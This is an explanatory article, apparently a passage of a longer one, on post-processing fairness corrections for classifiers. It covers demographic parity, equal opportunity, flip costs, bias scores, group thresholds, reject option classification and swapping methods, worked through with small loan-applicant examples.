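# Flipping individual predictions to meet group fairness targets, and what it costs in accuracy

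## Scores, group fairness measures and what it means to flip a prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using patterns in past data. The simplest kind has two categories, positive and negative. Institutions use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which defendants are likely to reoffend. Most classifiers first compute a score, an estimate of the probability that a person's true label is positive (for example, that a borrower will repay), and then compare that score with a cut-off.

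The resulting decisions can affect groups differently. A lender's classifier may accept men far more often than women, or reject more of the good borrowers in one ethnic group than in another. Group fairness measures quantify these differences. One way to reduce a measured difference is to leave the classifier unchanged and change some of its predictions, turning a few rejections in one group into acceptances or a few acceptances in the other into rejections. Each such change is a flip. Flips are easy to make, but they usually reduce accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, because they replace the model's best guess about a person with its second-best guess.

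### From a score to a yes or no

The usual rule predicts positive when the score p is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that no other rule makes fewer errors on average if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and p is the true probability given the available information. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would set the threshold higher.

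We can also use scores to estimate accuracy before knowing anyone's true label. If a person has a score of 0.85, a positive prediction is right with probability 0.85. If the score is 0.30, a negative prediction is right with probability 0.70. The sum of these probabilities over everyone is the expected number of correct predictions.

That sum is only as good as the scores, which need to be calibrated: they must match observed frequencies, so that of all the people with a score of 0.7, about 70% are truly positive. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a positive true label:

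P(Y = 1 | score = p) ≈ p, for every value of p

Good decisions do not guarantee that scores match the true frequencies. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a simulation in which every person's true probability was either 0.8 or 0.2. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was fitted to 1,000 examples. Its error rate was 20.3%, close to the best possible rate of 20%, but its scores missed the true frequencies by 0.13 on average.

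A correction that compares groups needs scores that are calibrated within each group. If a score of 0.45 meant a 45% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in another, the correction would flip the wrong people's predictions. Ordinary training often produces group calibration without special effort. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a model's departure from group calibration is bounded by an amount that depends on how far the model falls short of the best possible score. This guarantees little when the model is poor, so it is still worth checking calibration separately for each group on fresh labelled data.

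### Twenty applicants

Suppose that twenty people apply for a loan, ten from group A, the advantaged group, and ten from group B. A positive label means that the person would repay. The scores, which are calibrated in both groups, are these:

| Group | Accepted at a threshold of 0.5 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.34, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

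The classifier accepts six of the ten people in A and two of the ten in B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the positive prediction, is 60% in A and 20% in B.

The expected number of correct predictions is 7.65 in group A (4.65 among the accepted and 3.00 among the rejected) and 7.51 in group B (1.70 and 5.81). The total is 15.16 out of 20, an expected accuracy of 75.8%. The model is about equally accurate for the two groups, even though it accepts three times as many people from A.

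The scores in a group add up to the number of people expected to repay, which is 5.65 in A and 3.89 in B. The base rates, the shares whose true label is positive, are therefore 56.5% and 38.9%. So A does contain more good borrowers, but not three times as many. The threshold widens the difference by accepting slightly more people in A than are expected to repay, but only about half as many in B, because much of B's expected repayment comes from people who each score below 0.5.

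### Measuring the gap between groups

Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal selection rates. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction. The usual measure of failure is a difference:

demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)|

For the twenty applicants it is 0.60 − 0.20, or 40 points. The disparate impact ratio compares the same two rates by division:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | group A)

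Here the ratio is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. The gap and the ratio can lead to different judgments of how bad a disparity is. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a hiring example in which four of five men and two of five women get the job. The gap is again 40 points, but the ratio is 0.5.

Researchers commonly treat a gap below 0.1, or a ratio of at least 0.8, as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses both cut-offs and describes them as conventions, not legal standards. The figure of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, which US law on credit discrimination does not adopt. According to *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, the rule has no validity outside federal employment law, and even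 there a breach is only preliminary evidence of discrimination. A ratio of 0.33 is therefore a reason to examine a lender's model closely, but it does not settle whether the lender has broken the law.

Neither selection-rate measure takes any account of who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two that do. Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is positive:

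P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

This probability is the true positive rate. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would not repay, so that the false positive rates match too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1

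As its single figure for equalised odds, Fairlearn reports the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The twenty applicants have no recorded labels, but calibrated scores let us calculate expected rates. In group A, 4.65 of the 5.65 expected repayers get a loan, a true positive rate of 82.3%. In group B, 1.70 of the 3.89 expected repayers do, a rate of 43.7%. The expected false positive rates are 31.0% in A (1.35 of 4.35) and 4.9% in B (0.30 of 6.11).

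| Measure | What it compares | Needs true labels? | Twenty applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Selection rates, by subtraction | No | 40 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | Selection rates, by division | No | 0.33 |
| Equal opportunity gap | True positive rates | Yes | 38.6 points (expected) |
| Equalised odds gap | True and false positive rates, larger difference | Yes | 38.6 points (expected) |

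All four measures require knowing each person's group. True labels are harder to get in practice, since a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Calibrated scores can replace the missing labels, as in the table, but checking the calibration also requires labels.

Which measure to use is disputed. Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. Second, a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. Among the twenty applicants, accepting exactly the people who would repay would produce an expected gap in acceptance rates of 17.6 points. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds.

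A "perfect" predictor is perfect only at reproducing the labels. If past discrimination shaped those labels, a model can satisfy equalised odds and still carry the discrimination forward. Fairlearn's guide suggests demographic parity as a possible choice for data with known biases. The choice of measure therefore depends largely on whether the labels record what the decision-maker cares about. Users can't always avoid this choice by imposing every measure at once. According to a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova, cited by Narla, several common measures cannot all hold when base rates differ, except in narrow cases.

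### The standard test data and their faults

Doubts about labels apply with some force to the datasets on which researchers try out their corrections. Five of them come up again and again:

- Adult holds records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict recidivism within two years.
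- German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, each labelled a good or bad credit risk.
- ACSIncome poses the same income question as Adult for 1,664,500 people in 2018 US census data.
- CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, useful for testing corrections on image classifiers.

The three older datasets are used most often. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. The same three were also the most used in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025). All three have drawn serious published criticism.

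The $50,000 income threshold in Adult was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021, *Retiring Adult*). A model can therefore be accurate on those two groups by mostly predicting incomes below the threshold. An ordinary logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the data with actual incomes and varied the threshold. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so estimates from Adult are likely to understate how much accuracy is lost by meeting fairness targets. ACSIncome, which Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, keeps the $50,000 threshold for comparison, though they also supply versions with other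 thresholds.

COMPAS has a deeper problem because its labels record new arrests, not new offences, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Fabris and colleagues conclude that a classifier with equal true positive rates across groups on these data may still treat the groups quite unequally when judged by who really reoffends. The data also contain too many recidivists. Barenstein (2019) discovered in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica, the news organisation that assembled the data to audit the risk tool, had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend.

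The German Credit dataset cannot support comparisons between men and women, which is what fairness researchers most often want it for. Single men have the same code in the file as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. Many studies have extracted a "sex" variable anyway, some years after a corrected description of the data came out. Their comparisons of men with women deserve very little weight.

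Researchers keep using these datasets mainly to compare new results with old ones, according to *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025). That is a reasonable justification for using them to rank methods, but a much weaker one for using them to predict what a correction would do at an actual bank or court.

### Changing the finished predictions

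A fairness correction can be made at three points. Pre-processing alters the training data, in-processing builds the fairness goal into training, and post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it. Narla notes that post-processing is practical for the many organisations that buy their model from a vendor or reach it through an online interface, and so cannot change its training.

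The idea of flipping began with training labels. In *Classifying without discriminating*, Kamiran and Calders (2009) changed as few labels as they could, as unobtrusively as they could, and then trained a model on the altered data. In 2012, Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang instead flipped the model's predictions that lay close to the threshold. They assumed that bias is most likely to have affected these ambiguous cases, as the course text *Post-processing Algorithms* explains. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro described a way to flip predictions so that error rates match across groups.

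A flip changes a person's predicted label but not their score or their true outcome, such as whether they would repay a loan. A flip from negative to positive is a promotion, and the reverse is a demotion. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with a score of 0.65 whom the model approves but the corrected system rejects.

Among the twenty applicants, promoting the person in group B with a score of 0.45 raises B's selection rate from 20% to 30% and cuts the demographic parity gap from 40 points to 30. Demoting the person in group A with a score of 0.55 instead would have the same effect on the gap, and doing both cuts it to 20 points. The effect on equal opportunity is less certain, because a promotion raises B's true positive rate only if the person would repay. The applicant with a score of 0.45 has a 45% chance of repaying, so accepting them is slightly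 more likely to be wrong than rejecting them.

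## What one flip costs and what it buys

Promoting the applicant with a score of 0.45 lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 45%, an average loss of 0.10 correct predictions. In a hundred such promotions, about 45 wrong predictions would become right and 55 right ones would become wrong, a net loss of about ten.

The same subtraction gives the cost of any flip. If the model's prediction is right with probability q, the opposite prediction is right with probability 1 − q, so the flip loses q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, correct predictions on average. For someone the model accepts, q is the score p and the loss is 2p − 1. For someone it rejects, q is 1 − p and the loss is 1 − 2p. One formula covers both cases:

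flip cost = |2p − 1|

Flipping a prediction at a score of 0.5 doesn't change the expected number of correct predictions, because both predictions are equally likely to be right. At a score of 0 or 1, the flip is certain to replace a right answer with a wrong one, which lowers that number by one.

Because the formula doubles the score, an error of 0.03 in the score becomes an error of 0.06 in the flip cost. A large enough error can make a flip that improves accuracy look like one that reduces it, so all the calculations below assume calibrated scores.

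They also assume that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a lender gives a bad loan the weight c and a missed good borrower the weight 1 − c. Accepting someone with a score of p then has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and rejecting them has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. The first minus the second is c − p, so the lender's best threshold is c, and a flip raises the expected cost by |p − c|. The reasoning below still holds if distance from c replaces distance from 0.5.

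### The price per point of gap

Flipping one prediction in a group of n people changes that group's selection rate, and therefore the demographic parity gap, by 1/n. Only promotions in the disadvantaged group and demotions in the advantaged group narrow the gap. The opposite flips would widen it and lose accuracy too.

Accuracy is a share of all N people, so one flip lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N. Dividing this loss by the 1/n of gap that the flip removes gives a price:

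price per unit of gap = |2p − 1| × n/N

Each group contains ten of the twenty applicants, so each applicant's price is half their flip cost. The table lists the four flips with the lowest prices, in order.

| Flip | Flip cost | Accuracy points lost per point of gap | Gap afterwards | Total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 points | 0 |
| Demote A 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 30 points | 0.5 points |
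| Promote B 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20 points | 1.0 points |
| Promote B 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| Demote A 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 3.5 points |

After the four flips the lender accepts four people from each group, and expected accuracy has fallen from 75.8% to 72.3%.

The order of the flips doesn't affect the total loss in accuracy because, as Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues point out, each person's flip adds its own loss, whatever happens to everyone else. Choosing the promotions and demotions with the smallest losses therefore minimizes the total for a given number of each. Among the other ways to reach parity, three promotions and one demotion would lose 0.72 of a correct prediction, only slightly more than the 0.70 in the table. Four promotions would lose 1.02 and four demotions 1.60.

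### Why the last points cost the most

Closing the first half of the gap, from 40 points to 20, lowers accuracy by 1.0 point, and closing the second half lowers it by another 2.5. The trade-off curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the gap, therefore starts nearly flat and gets steeper as the gap approaches zero.

This is because the flips that reduce accuracy least are for people whose scores are closest to the threshold, and there are only so many of them. Later flips have to change more confident predictions. Suppose that scores are spread evenly on both sides of 0.5 in both groups. Closing twice as much of the gap then means flipping twice as many predictions and going twice as far from the threshold to find them. The average flip reduces accuracy by twice as much, so the total loss is four times as large. On these assumptions, the first half of the gap accounts for a quarter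 of the total loss. Among the twenty applicants, it accounts for 29%.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, however the scores are spread, the best attainable curve steepens like this or is straight when the fairness measure is linear, meaning that each person's prediction adds a fixed amount to the gap. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both linear. The curve can't bend the other way because two rules can be mixed at random. If one rule leaves a gap of 20 points and loses 1.0 point of accuracy, and another leaves no gap and loses 3.5, tossing a coin between them for each applicant leaves an expected gap of 10 points and loses 2.25. The best rule for a 10-point gap can't do worse than that, and in the table it loses 2.0.

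The same pattern appears in real data, though it is weaker. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), by the same three researchers, tests a group-threshold method on the Adult income data, tightening the permitted gap from 14 points to zero in steps of two and averaging the results over 1,000 repetitions. Accuracy was 80.8% at a limit of 14 points, 80.5% at 10 and 79.1% at zero. It fell by 0.1 of a point in the first step and by about 0.3 in each step below 8 points. At the limit of zero, the measured gap still averaged 0.8 points, because the method estimates its thresholds from a finite sample. The whole correction lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, which is a small loss, but Adult's high income threshold tends to make such losses look smaller than they would be elsewhere.

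### Groups of unequal size

If group A triples in size, with three people at each of its ten scores, it has thirty members. B still has ten, so the lender has forty applicants. The selection rates are still 60% and 20%, and the gap is still 40 points. Each flip still loses the same expected number of correct predictions, but a flip in A now narrows the gap by about 3.3 points instead of 10.

| Flip | Flip cost | Gap closed | Accuracy points lost per point of gap |
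|---|---|---|---|
| Promote B 0.45 | 0.10 | 10 points | 0.025 |
| Promote B 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 points | 0.05 |
| Demote A 0.55 (each of three people) | 0.10 | 3.3 points | 0.075 |
| Promote B 0.34 | 0.32 | 10 points | 0.08 |
| Promote B 0.30 | 0.40 | 10 points | 0.10 |
| Demote A 0.65 (each of three people) | 0.30 | 3.3 points | 0.225 |

Working down the list, we reach parity after three promotions in B (0.45, 0.40 and 0.34) and three demotions in A (the three people at 0.55). These flips lose an expected 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.92 correct predictions out of 40, or 2.3 points of accuracy. Both groups end at a selection rate of 50%.

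A flip in the smaller group narrows the gap more for the same loss of accuracy. Accuracy counts every applicant equally, but the gap is the difference between two group averages, and one person moves an average of ten people three times as far as an average of thirty. Promoting the person in B with a score of 0.45 and demoting a person in A with a score of 0.55 each add 0.10 expected errors, but the promotion narrows the gap by 10 points and the demotion by 3.3.

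Ignoring group size wastes accuracy. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues describe greedy swapping, a simple method that makes the useful flips in order of distance from 0.5 until the fairness target is met. Applied to the forty applicants, it would promote the 0.45 and the 0.40 in B and demote all six people in A at 0.55 and 0.65. This also achieves parity, at a selection rate of 40%, but loses 1.50 correct predictions, or 3.75 points of accuracy. The loss is larger than necessary because the method demotes three people at a flip cost of 0.30 each and stops before reaching a person in B whose promotion, at a flip cost of 0.32, would have closed just as much of the gap. Their preferred method avoids this by comparing the total flip cost of every end point that meets the target.

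### Bias scores

*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) proves that no other selection of flips does better than working down a list ordered by accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained. The proof also covers cases where a person's group is uncertain. The paper describes a correction using three functions of X, where X is everything the model knows about a person.

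- The modification rule κ(X) is the probability that the correction flips this person's prediction. A rule without any randomness has κ equal to 0 or 1 for everyone.
- The confidence η(X) is 2P(Y = Ŷ | X) − 1, which is the flip cost |2p − 1| under another name. (Many other papers, including those by Zeng and colleagues, use the letter η for the score itself.)
- The parity effect f(X) measures how much a flip narrows the gap, taken as A's selection rate minus B's:

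f(X) = (2Ŷ − 1) × [P(group A | X) / P(group A) − P(group B | X) / P(group B)]

The factor 2Ŷ − 1 is +1 for someone the model accepts and −1 for someone it rejects. When X determines the person's group, one of the two probabilities given X is 1 and the other is 0. If π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, an accepted member of A has f = 1/π_A and a rejected member of B has f = 1/π_B. Rejected members of A and accepted members of B have negative f, since flipping them would widen the gap.

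With E standing for the average over the population, the effects of a correction are:

new accuracy = old accuracy − E[κ(X) η(X)]

new gap = old gap − E[κ(X) f(X)]

The bias score divides what a flip buys by what it costs:

s(X) = f(X) / η(X)

When groups are known, the bias score is the reciprocal of the expected accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. In the twenty-person example, the A applicant at 0.55 has f = 2 and η = 0.10, which gives a bias score of 20 and a loss of 1/20, or 0.05, per unit of gap. The other applicants in the first table have scores of 20, 10 and 6.7. The next to be flipped would be the B applicant at 0.34, with a score of 6.25.

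Under the theorem, for any tolerance δ above zero, there is a best possible correction that flips exactly the people whose bias score passes a single cut-off t. If B were the advantaged group, f would change sign and the cut-off would be negative. Equal opportunity also needs one score per person, with a different f, while equalised odds needs two scores per person and a cut-off line instead of a cut-off point.

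Chen and colleagues prove the demographic parity case by adapting the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, the test that detects the most real effects also applies a cut-off to a ratio.

1. Let κ be the rule that flips everyone with a bias score above t. Suppose that some rival rule κ′ loses exactly as much accuracy but leaves a smaller gap.
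2. Equal accuracy means that E[(κ′ − κ)η] = 0. A smaller gap means that E[(κ′ − κ)f] > 0.
3. Write m for (κ′ − κ)η, the extra accuracy that the rival loses on people with features X. Because f = s × η, the two conditions become E[m] = 0 and E[m × s] > 0.
4. Where m is positive, the rival flips people whom κ leaves alone, and their bias scores are at most t. Where m is negative, the rival leaves alone people whom κ flips, and their bias scores are above t. Either way, m × s is no larger than m × t.
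5. Averaging over everyone gives E[m × s] ≤ t × E[m] = 0, which contradicts step 3. No such rival exists.

Step 5 also covers rivals that lose less accuracy than κ. For them E[m] is negative, so E[m × s] is negative too, and they leave a larger gap. The original has two inequality signs reversed, at the points that correspond to steps 2 and 5, but this doesn't affect the result.

The theorem assumes that bias scores vary continuously, so that a small change in the cut-off flips only a few more people. This assumption fails for small groups. Suppose the lender with forty applicants will tolerate a gap of 7 points. If it flips predictions in order of bias score, the gap is 10 points after five flips and zero after the sixth, at a total cost of 0.92. Promoting the same three people in B but demoting only one of the three people at 0.55 would leave a gap of 6.7 points and cost just 0.72. One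 remedy is to randomise at the cut-off, as Zeng and colleagues do in the general form of their result. Making the first five flips and then promoting the B applicant at 0.34 with probability 0.3 gives an expected gap of 7 points at an expected cost of 0.70. With thousands of applicants and few tied scores, each flip changes the gap so little that the problem practically disappears.

### The same rule as a pair of thresholds

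When the decision-maker knows everyone's group, it can apply the cut-off without calculating any bias scores. An accepted member of A has the bias score (1/π_A) / (2p − 1). This is above t exactly when 2p − 1 is below 1/(t × π_A). Write λ for 1/t and rearrange, and the correction demotes members of A whose scores are below ½ + λ/(2π_A). The same steps for rejected members of B show that it promotes those with scores above ½ − λ/(2π_B). The whole correction therefore amounts to replacing the single threshold of 0.5 with two group thresholds:

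threshold for A = ½ + λ/(2π_A)

threshold for B = ½ − λ/(2π_B)

Both versions of the example confirm this.

| | 10 in A, 10 in B | 30 in A, 10 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares π_A and π_B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Values of λ that give parity | 0.15 to 0.16, say 0.155 | 0.08 to 0.10, say 0.09 |
| Threshold for A | 0.655 | 0.56 |
| Threshold for B | 0.345 | 0.32 |
| Accepted from A | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
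| Accepted from B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Expected accuracy lost | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |

The ranges for λ come from the lists of flips, ordered by how much accuracy each flip loses per point of gap it closes. Among the twenty applicants, this rate is 0.15 for the last flip that parity requires and 0.16 for the next one on the list. Among the forty, the rates are 0.08 and 0.10. So λ is the highest rate at which a flip still goes ahead, and in a large population it is also the slope of the trade-off curve at the chosen gap. λ is useful to report to whoever sets the tolerance, because a λ of 0.155 means that closing the last point of the gap lowered accuracy by about 0.155 points.

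Chen and colleagues wrote out the link to group thresholds for equal opportunity, where the formula differs, but the parity version above follows in the same way. Zeng and colleagues took a different route, using a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive the thresholds for any tolerance. According to them, researchers had known since 2017 that the most accurate rules meeting certain exact fairness targets are group thresholds, but not what the thresholds were. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the same parity formula and search for λ starting from zero, which gives the uncorrected classifier. They add that λ never needs to exceed the population share of the larger group.

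Anyone copying the formula should check that the denominator includes the 2. One corollary in the paper by Zeng and colleagues omits it, although the theorem behind that corollary includes it. Without the 2, a λ of 0.155 would give the twenty applicants thresholds of 0.81 and 0.19, and the lender would accept three people from A and eight from B.

In the forty-person version, B's threshold moves by 0.18 and A's by 0.06, because the shift is inversely proportional to group size. If scores are about equally dense near 0.5 in both groups, the correction therefore flips about the same number of people in each, and in the example it flips three in each. But three people are 30% of B and only 10% of A, so the common selection rate ends up much closer to the larger group's original rate. If B had thirty members and A had ten, parity would again take three promotions and three demotions, but the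 common rate would be 30%, and half of the six accepted people in A would lose their loans.

### How far accuracy can move

The accuracy lost per flip is an average across people. For any one person, a flip either corrects a wrong prediction or makes a right one wrong, so it changes the number of correct predictions by exactly one. Flipping K of N predictions therefore changes accuracy by at most K/N in either direction, whether or not the scores are calibrated and however they were produced.

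For the twenty applicants, the four flips have an expected accuracy loss of 3.5 points, but accuracy could rise or fall by up to 20 points depending on who repays. If the four people's repayments are independent, there is a 45% chance that accuracy falls, a 35% chance that it stays the same and a 19% chance that it rises. A lender that tried the correction on so few people could easily see a gain and conclude that meeting the fairness target does not reduce accuracy. With thousands of flips, chance variation largely averages out, and the change in accuracy will be close to the sum of the expected losses from each flip, provided the scores are calibrated.

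The bound also means that accuracy can change by a given number of percentage points only if at least that percentage of predictions changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), a study of how predictions shift when developers update a model, gives the example of two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. They must disagree on at least 1% of cases, and could disagree on as many as 19% if they never err on the same case. A small loss of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a correction affected few people. In the forty-person example, accuracy falls by 2.3 points, but decisions change for six applicants, or 15% of the total.

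## Choosing whom to flip to equalise selection rates

Closing the 40-point gap among the twenty applicants takes at least four flips. Flipping two accepted people in A and two rejected people in B at random would lose 2.0 correct predictions on average, or 10 points of accuracy. Flipping the people closest to the threshold would lose only 0.70, or 3.5 points. Kamiran and Calders compared random and score-based flips on US census income data, using three kinds of classifier, and found the score-based flips considerably better.

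The four procedures below all use scores to choose whom to flip. They make the same flips for the twenty applicants but not for the forty, where group A is three times as large as B.

### Reject option classification

A classifier with a reject option declines to label the cases it is least sure about. The fairness correction that Kamiran, Karim and Zhang built on this idea in 2012 labels those cases by group instead:

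1. Choose a width θ. The critical region runs from 0.5 − θ to 0.5 + θ, including both edges.
2. Accept everyone in the disadvantaged group whose score lies in the region.
3. Reject everyone in the advantaged group whose score lies in the region.
4. Leave all other predictions alone.
5. Measure the gap, and repeat with a different θ if it is too large.

A negative gap in the table means that B has the higher selection rate.

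| θ | Twenty applicants: flips | Gap | Correct predictions lost | Forty applicants: flips | Gap | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 20 points | 0.20 | 4 | 20 points | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 10 points | 0.40 | 5 | 10 points | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 8 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.16 | 5 | −10 points | 1.02 | 9 | −10 points | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 8 | −40 points | 2.42 | 14 | −40 points | 4.22 |

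For the twenty applicants, θ = 0.15 gives the same four flips as the correction that loses the least accuracy. A slightly wider region overshoots, and at θ = 0.25 the gap is as large as it was at the start, but in B's favour. The worked example in *Post-processing Algorithms* also overshoots. Its region from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers acceptances among citizens from six of six to four of six and raises them among non-citizens from one of four to three of four.

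With forty applicants, θ = 0.15 also reaches parity, but its eight flips lose 1.50 correct predictions, compared with 0.92 for the best six. No value of θ produces those six flips, because the band extends equally far above and below the threshold, regardless of group size. The six flips reach 0.16 below the threshold in B but only 0.05 above it in A.

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, state that the expected loss of accuracy is the minimum possible for any given width. (They use θ for the upper edge of the region, so a width of 0.15 here is θ = 0.65 in their paper.) This is true for a fixed number of flips. Among the forty applicants, no other eight useful flips lose less than 1.50. But the lender's goal is to close a gap, however many flips that takes.

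Replacing the band with the group thresholds of the previous section fixes this. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) turn the threshold formula into a procedure that estimates the group shares from the data and then searches for λ. The search is easy because raising λ never shifts the gap in A's favour. Their 2024 paper largely supersedes this report.

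Kamiran and colleagues give a separate argument for a symmetric band. They suppose that a biased decision-maker adds a fixed amount to the merit score of everyone in the favoured group and subtracts the same amount for everyone in the other group. This bias changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, and a band of the right width would undo it whatever the sizes of the groups. On this view the labels are wrong, so accuracy measured against them is not the right goal. The argument holds only if the bias is about equal in both directions, and someone has to estimate its size, for which they suggest using an unbiased dataset, if there is one, or a domain expert's judgment.

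They also offer a more cautious version, which flips a person in the region only if similar people in the other group mostly received the opposite label. This version flips fewer people, so it generally needs a wider region to close the same gap.

Many people will meet the method through AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. One published version of its code tries 100 classification thresholds with 50 widths each, keeps the combinations that leave a gap within a set limit (5 points by default), and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. It therefore needs true labels and may move the threshold away from 0.5. If no combination meets the limit, the code prints a warning and picks the one with the lowest (most negative) value of B's selection rate minus A's. That setting favours the advantaged group most, so a result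 that comes with this warning is best discarded.

### Massaging the predictions

Kamiran and Calders designed massaging for training labels, but it works on predictions too. It makes equal numbers of promotions and demotions, so the total number of acceptances stays the same:

1. List the rejected members of the disadvantaged group, highest score first.
2. List the accepted members of the advantaged group, lowest score first.
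3. Calculate M = gap × n_A × n_B / N, where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups and N is their sum. Round up to a whole number.
4. Promote the first M people on the first list and demote the first M on the other.

The formula works because one promotion and one demotion together reduce the gap by 1/n_A + 1/n_B, which equals N/(n_A × n_B). For the twenty applicants, M = 0.40 × 10 × 10 / 20 = 2, which gives the usual four flips. For the forty, M = 0.40 × 30 × 10 / 40 = 3, which gives the six best flips.

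Rounding M up can reverse the gap when groups are small. If the gap among the forty had been 30 points, M would have been 2.25. Rounding it up to three would shift the gap by 40 points and put B ahead by 10.

Massaging did well on the forty applicants partly by luck. The best correction makes about as many promotions as demotions when the share of A scoring just above 0.5 is similar to the share of B scoring just below it. If the two people in the original group A with scores of 0.55 and 0.65 had each scored 0.75 instead, massaging would still make two promotions and two demotions, but each demotion would now lose 0.50 correct predictions, bringing the total loss to 1.30. Four promotions and no demotions would lose 1.02.

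Kamiran and Calders also worked out the price of keeping the number of acceptances fixed when the classifier is perfect, so that every flip creates exactly one error. If the number is free, the best plan puts every flip in the smaller group. If it is fixed, half the flips have to be in the larger group, where each one does less. For each point of gap closed, the accuracy lost is:

free number of acceptances: the smaller group's share of the population

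fixed number of acceptances: 2 × (A's share) × (B's share)

Keeping the total number of selections fixed therefore multiplies the accuracy loss by twice the larger group's share. The loss is unchanged when the groups are equal in size, and 1.5 times as large when one group is three times the size of the other. With real classifiers, some flips in both groups lose little accuracy, and these can shrink the extra loss or, as among the forty applicants, remove it.

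### Greedy swapping

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues set out the greedy swapping of the previous section in four steps:

1. Put every possible promotion in the disadvantaged group and every possible demotion in the advantaged group into one list.
2. Sort the list by distance from 0.5, closest first.
3. Flip the first person on the list who has not yet been flipped.
4. Repeat until the gap meets the target.

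Greedy swapping ranks people by distance from 0.5, so it makes the same flips as the reject option in both versions of the example, including the eight that lose 1.50. But it can stop at any point in the list, while a band has to flip everyone with the same score together. If the lender accepts a gap of 7 points among the forty applicants, greedy swapping can demote just one of the three people at 0.65 and stop, with a total loss of 0.90, whereas a band has to demote all three.

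This is still more than the 0.72 that the best correction loses at the same tolerance.

### Optimal swapping

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues recommend comparing all the sensible end points before flipping any predictions. They plot the possibilities on a grid, with the number accepted from the disadvantaged group on the horizontal axis and the number accepted from the advantaged group on the vertical axis. The uncorrected classifier is the starting point. Each promotion moves one step to the right, and each demotion moves one step down. The fairness frontier is the line on which the two selection rates just meet the target, and every point on or below it is acceptable.

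1. Calculate the cost of each possible promotion and sort the costs, lowest first. Do the same for demotions.
2. Add up the costs along each list to get running totals.
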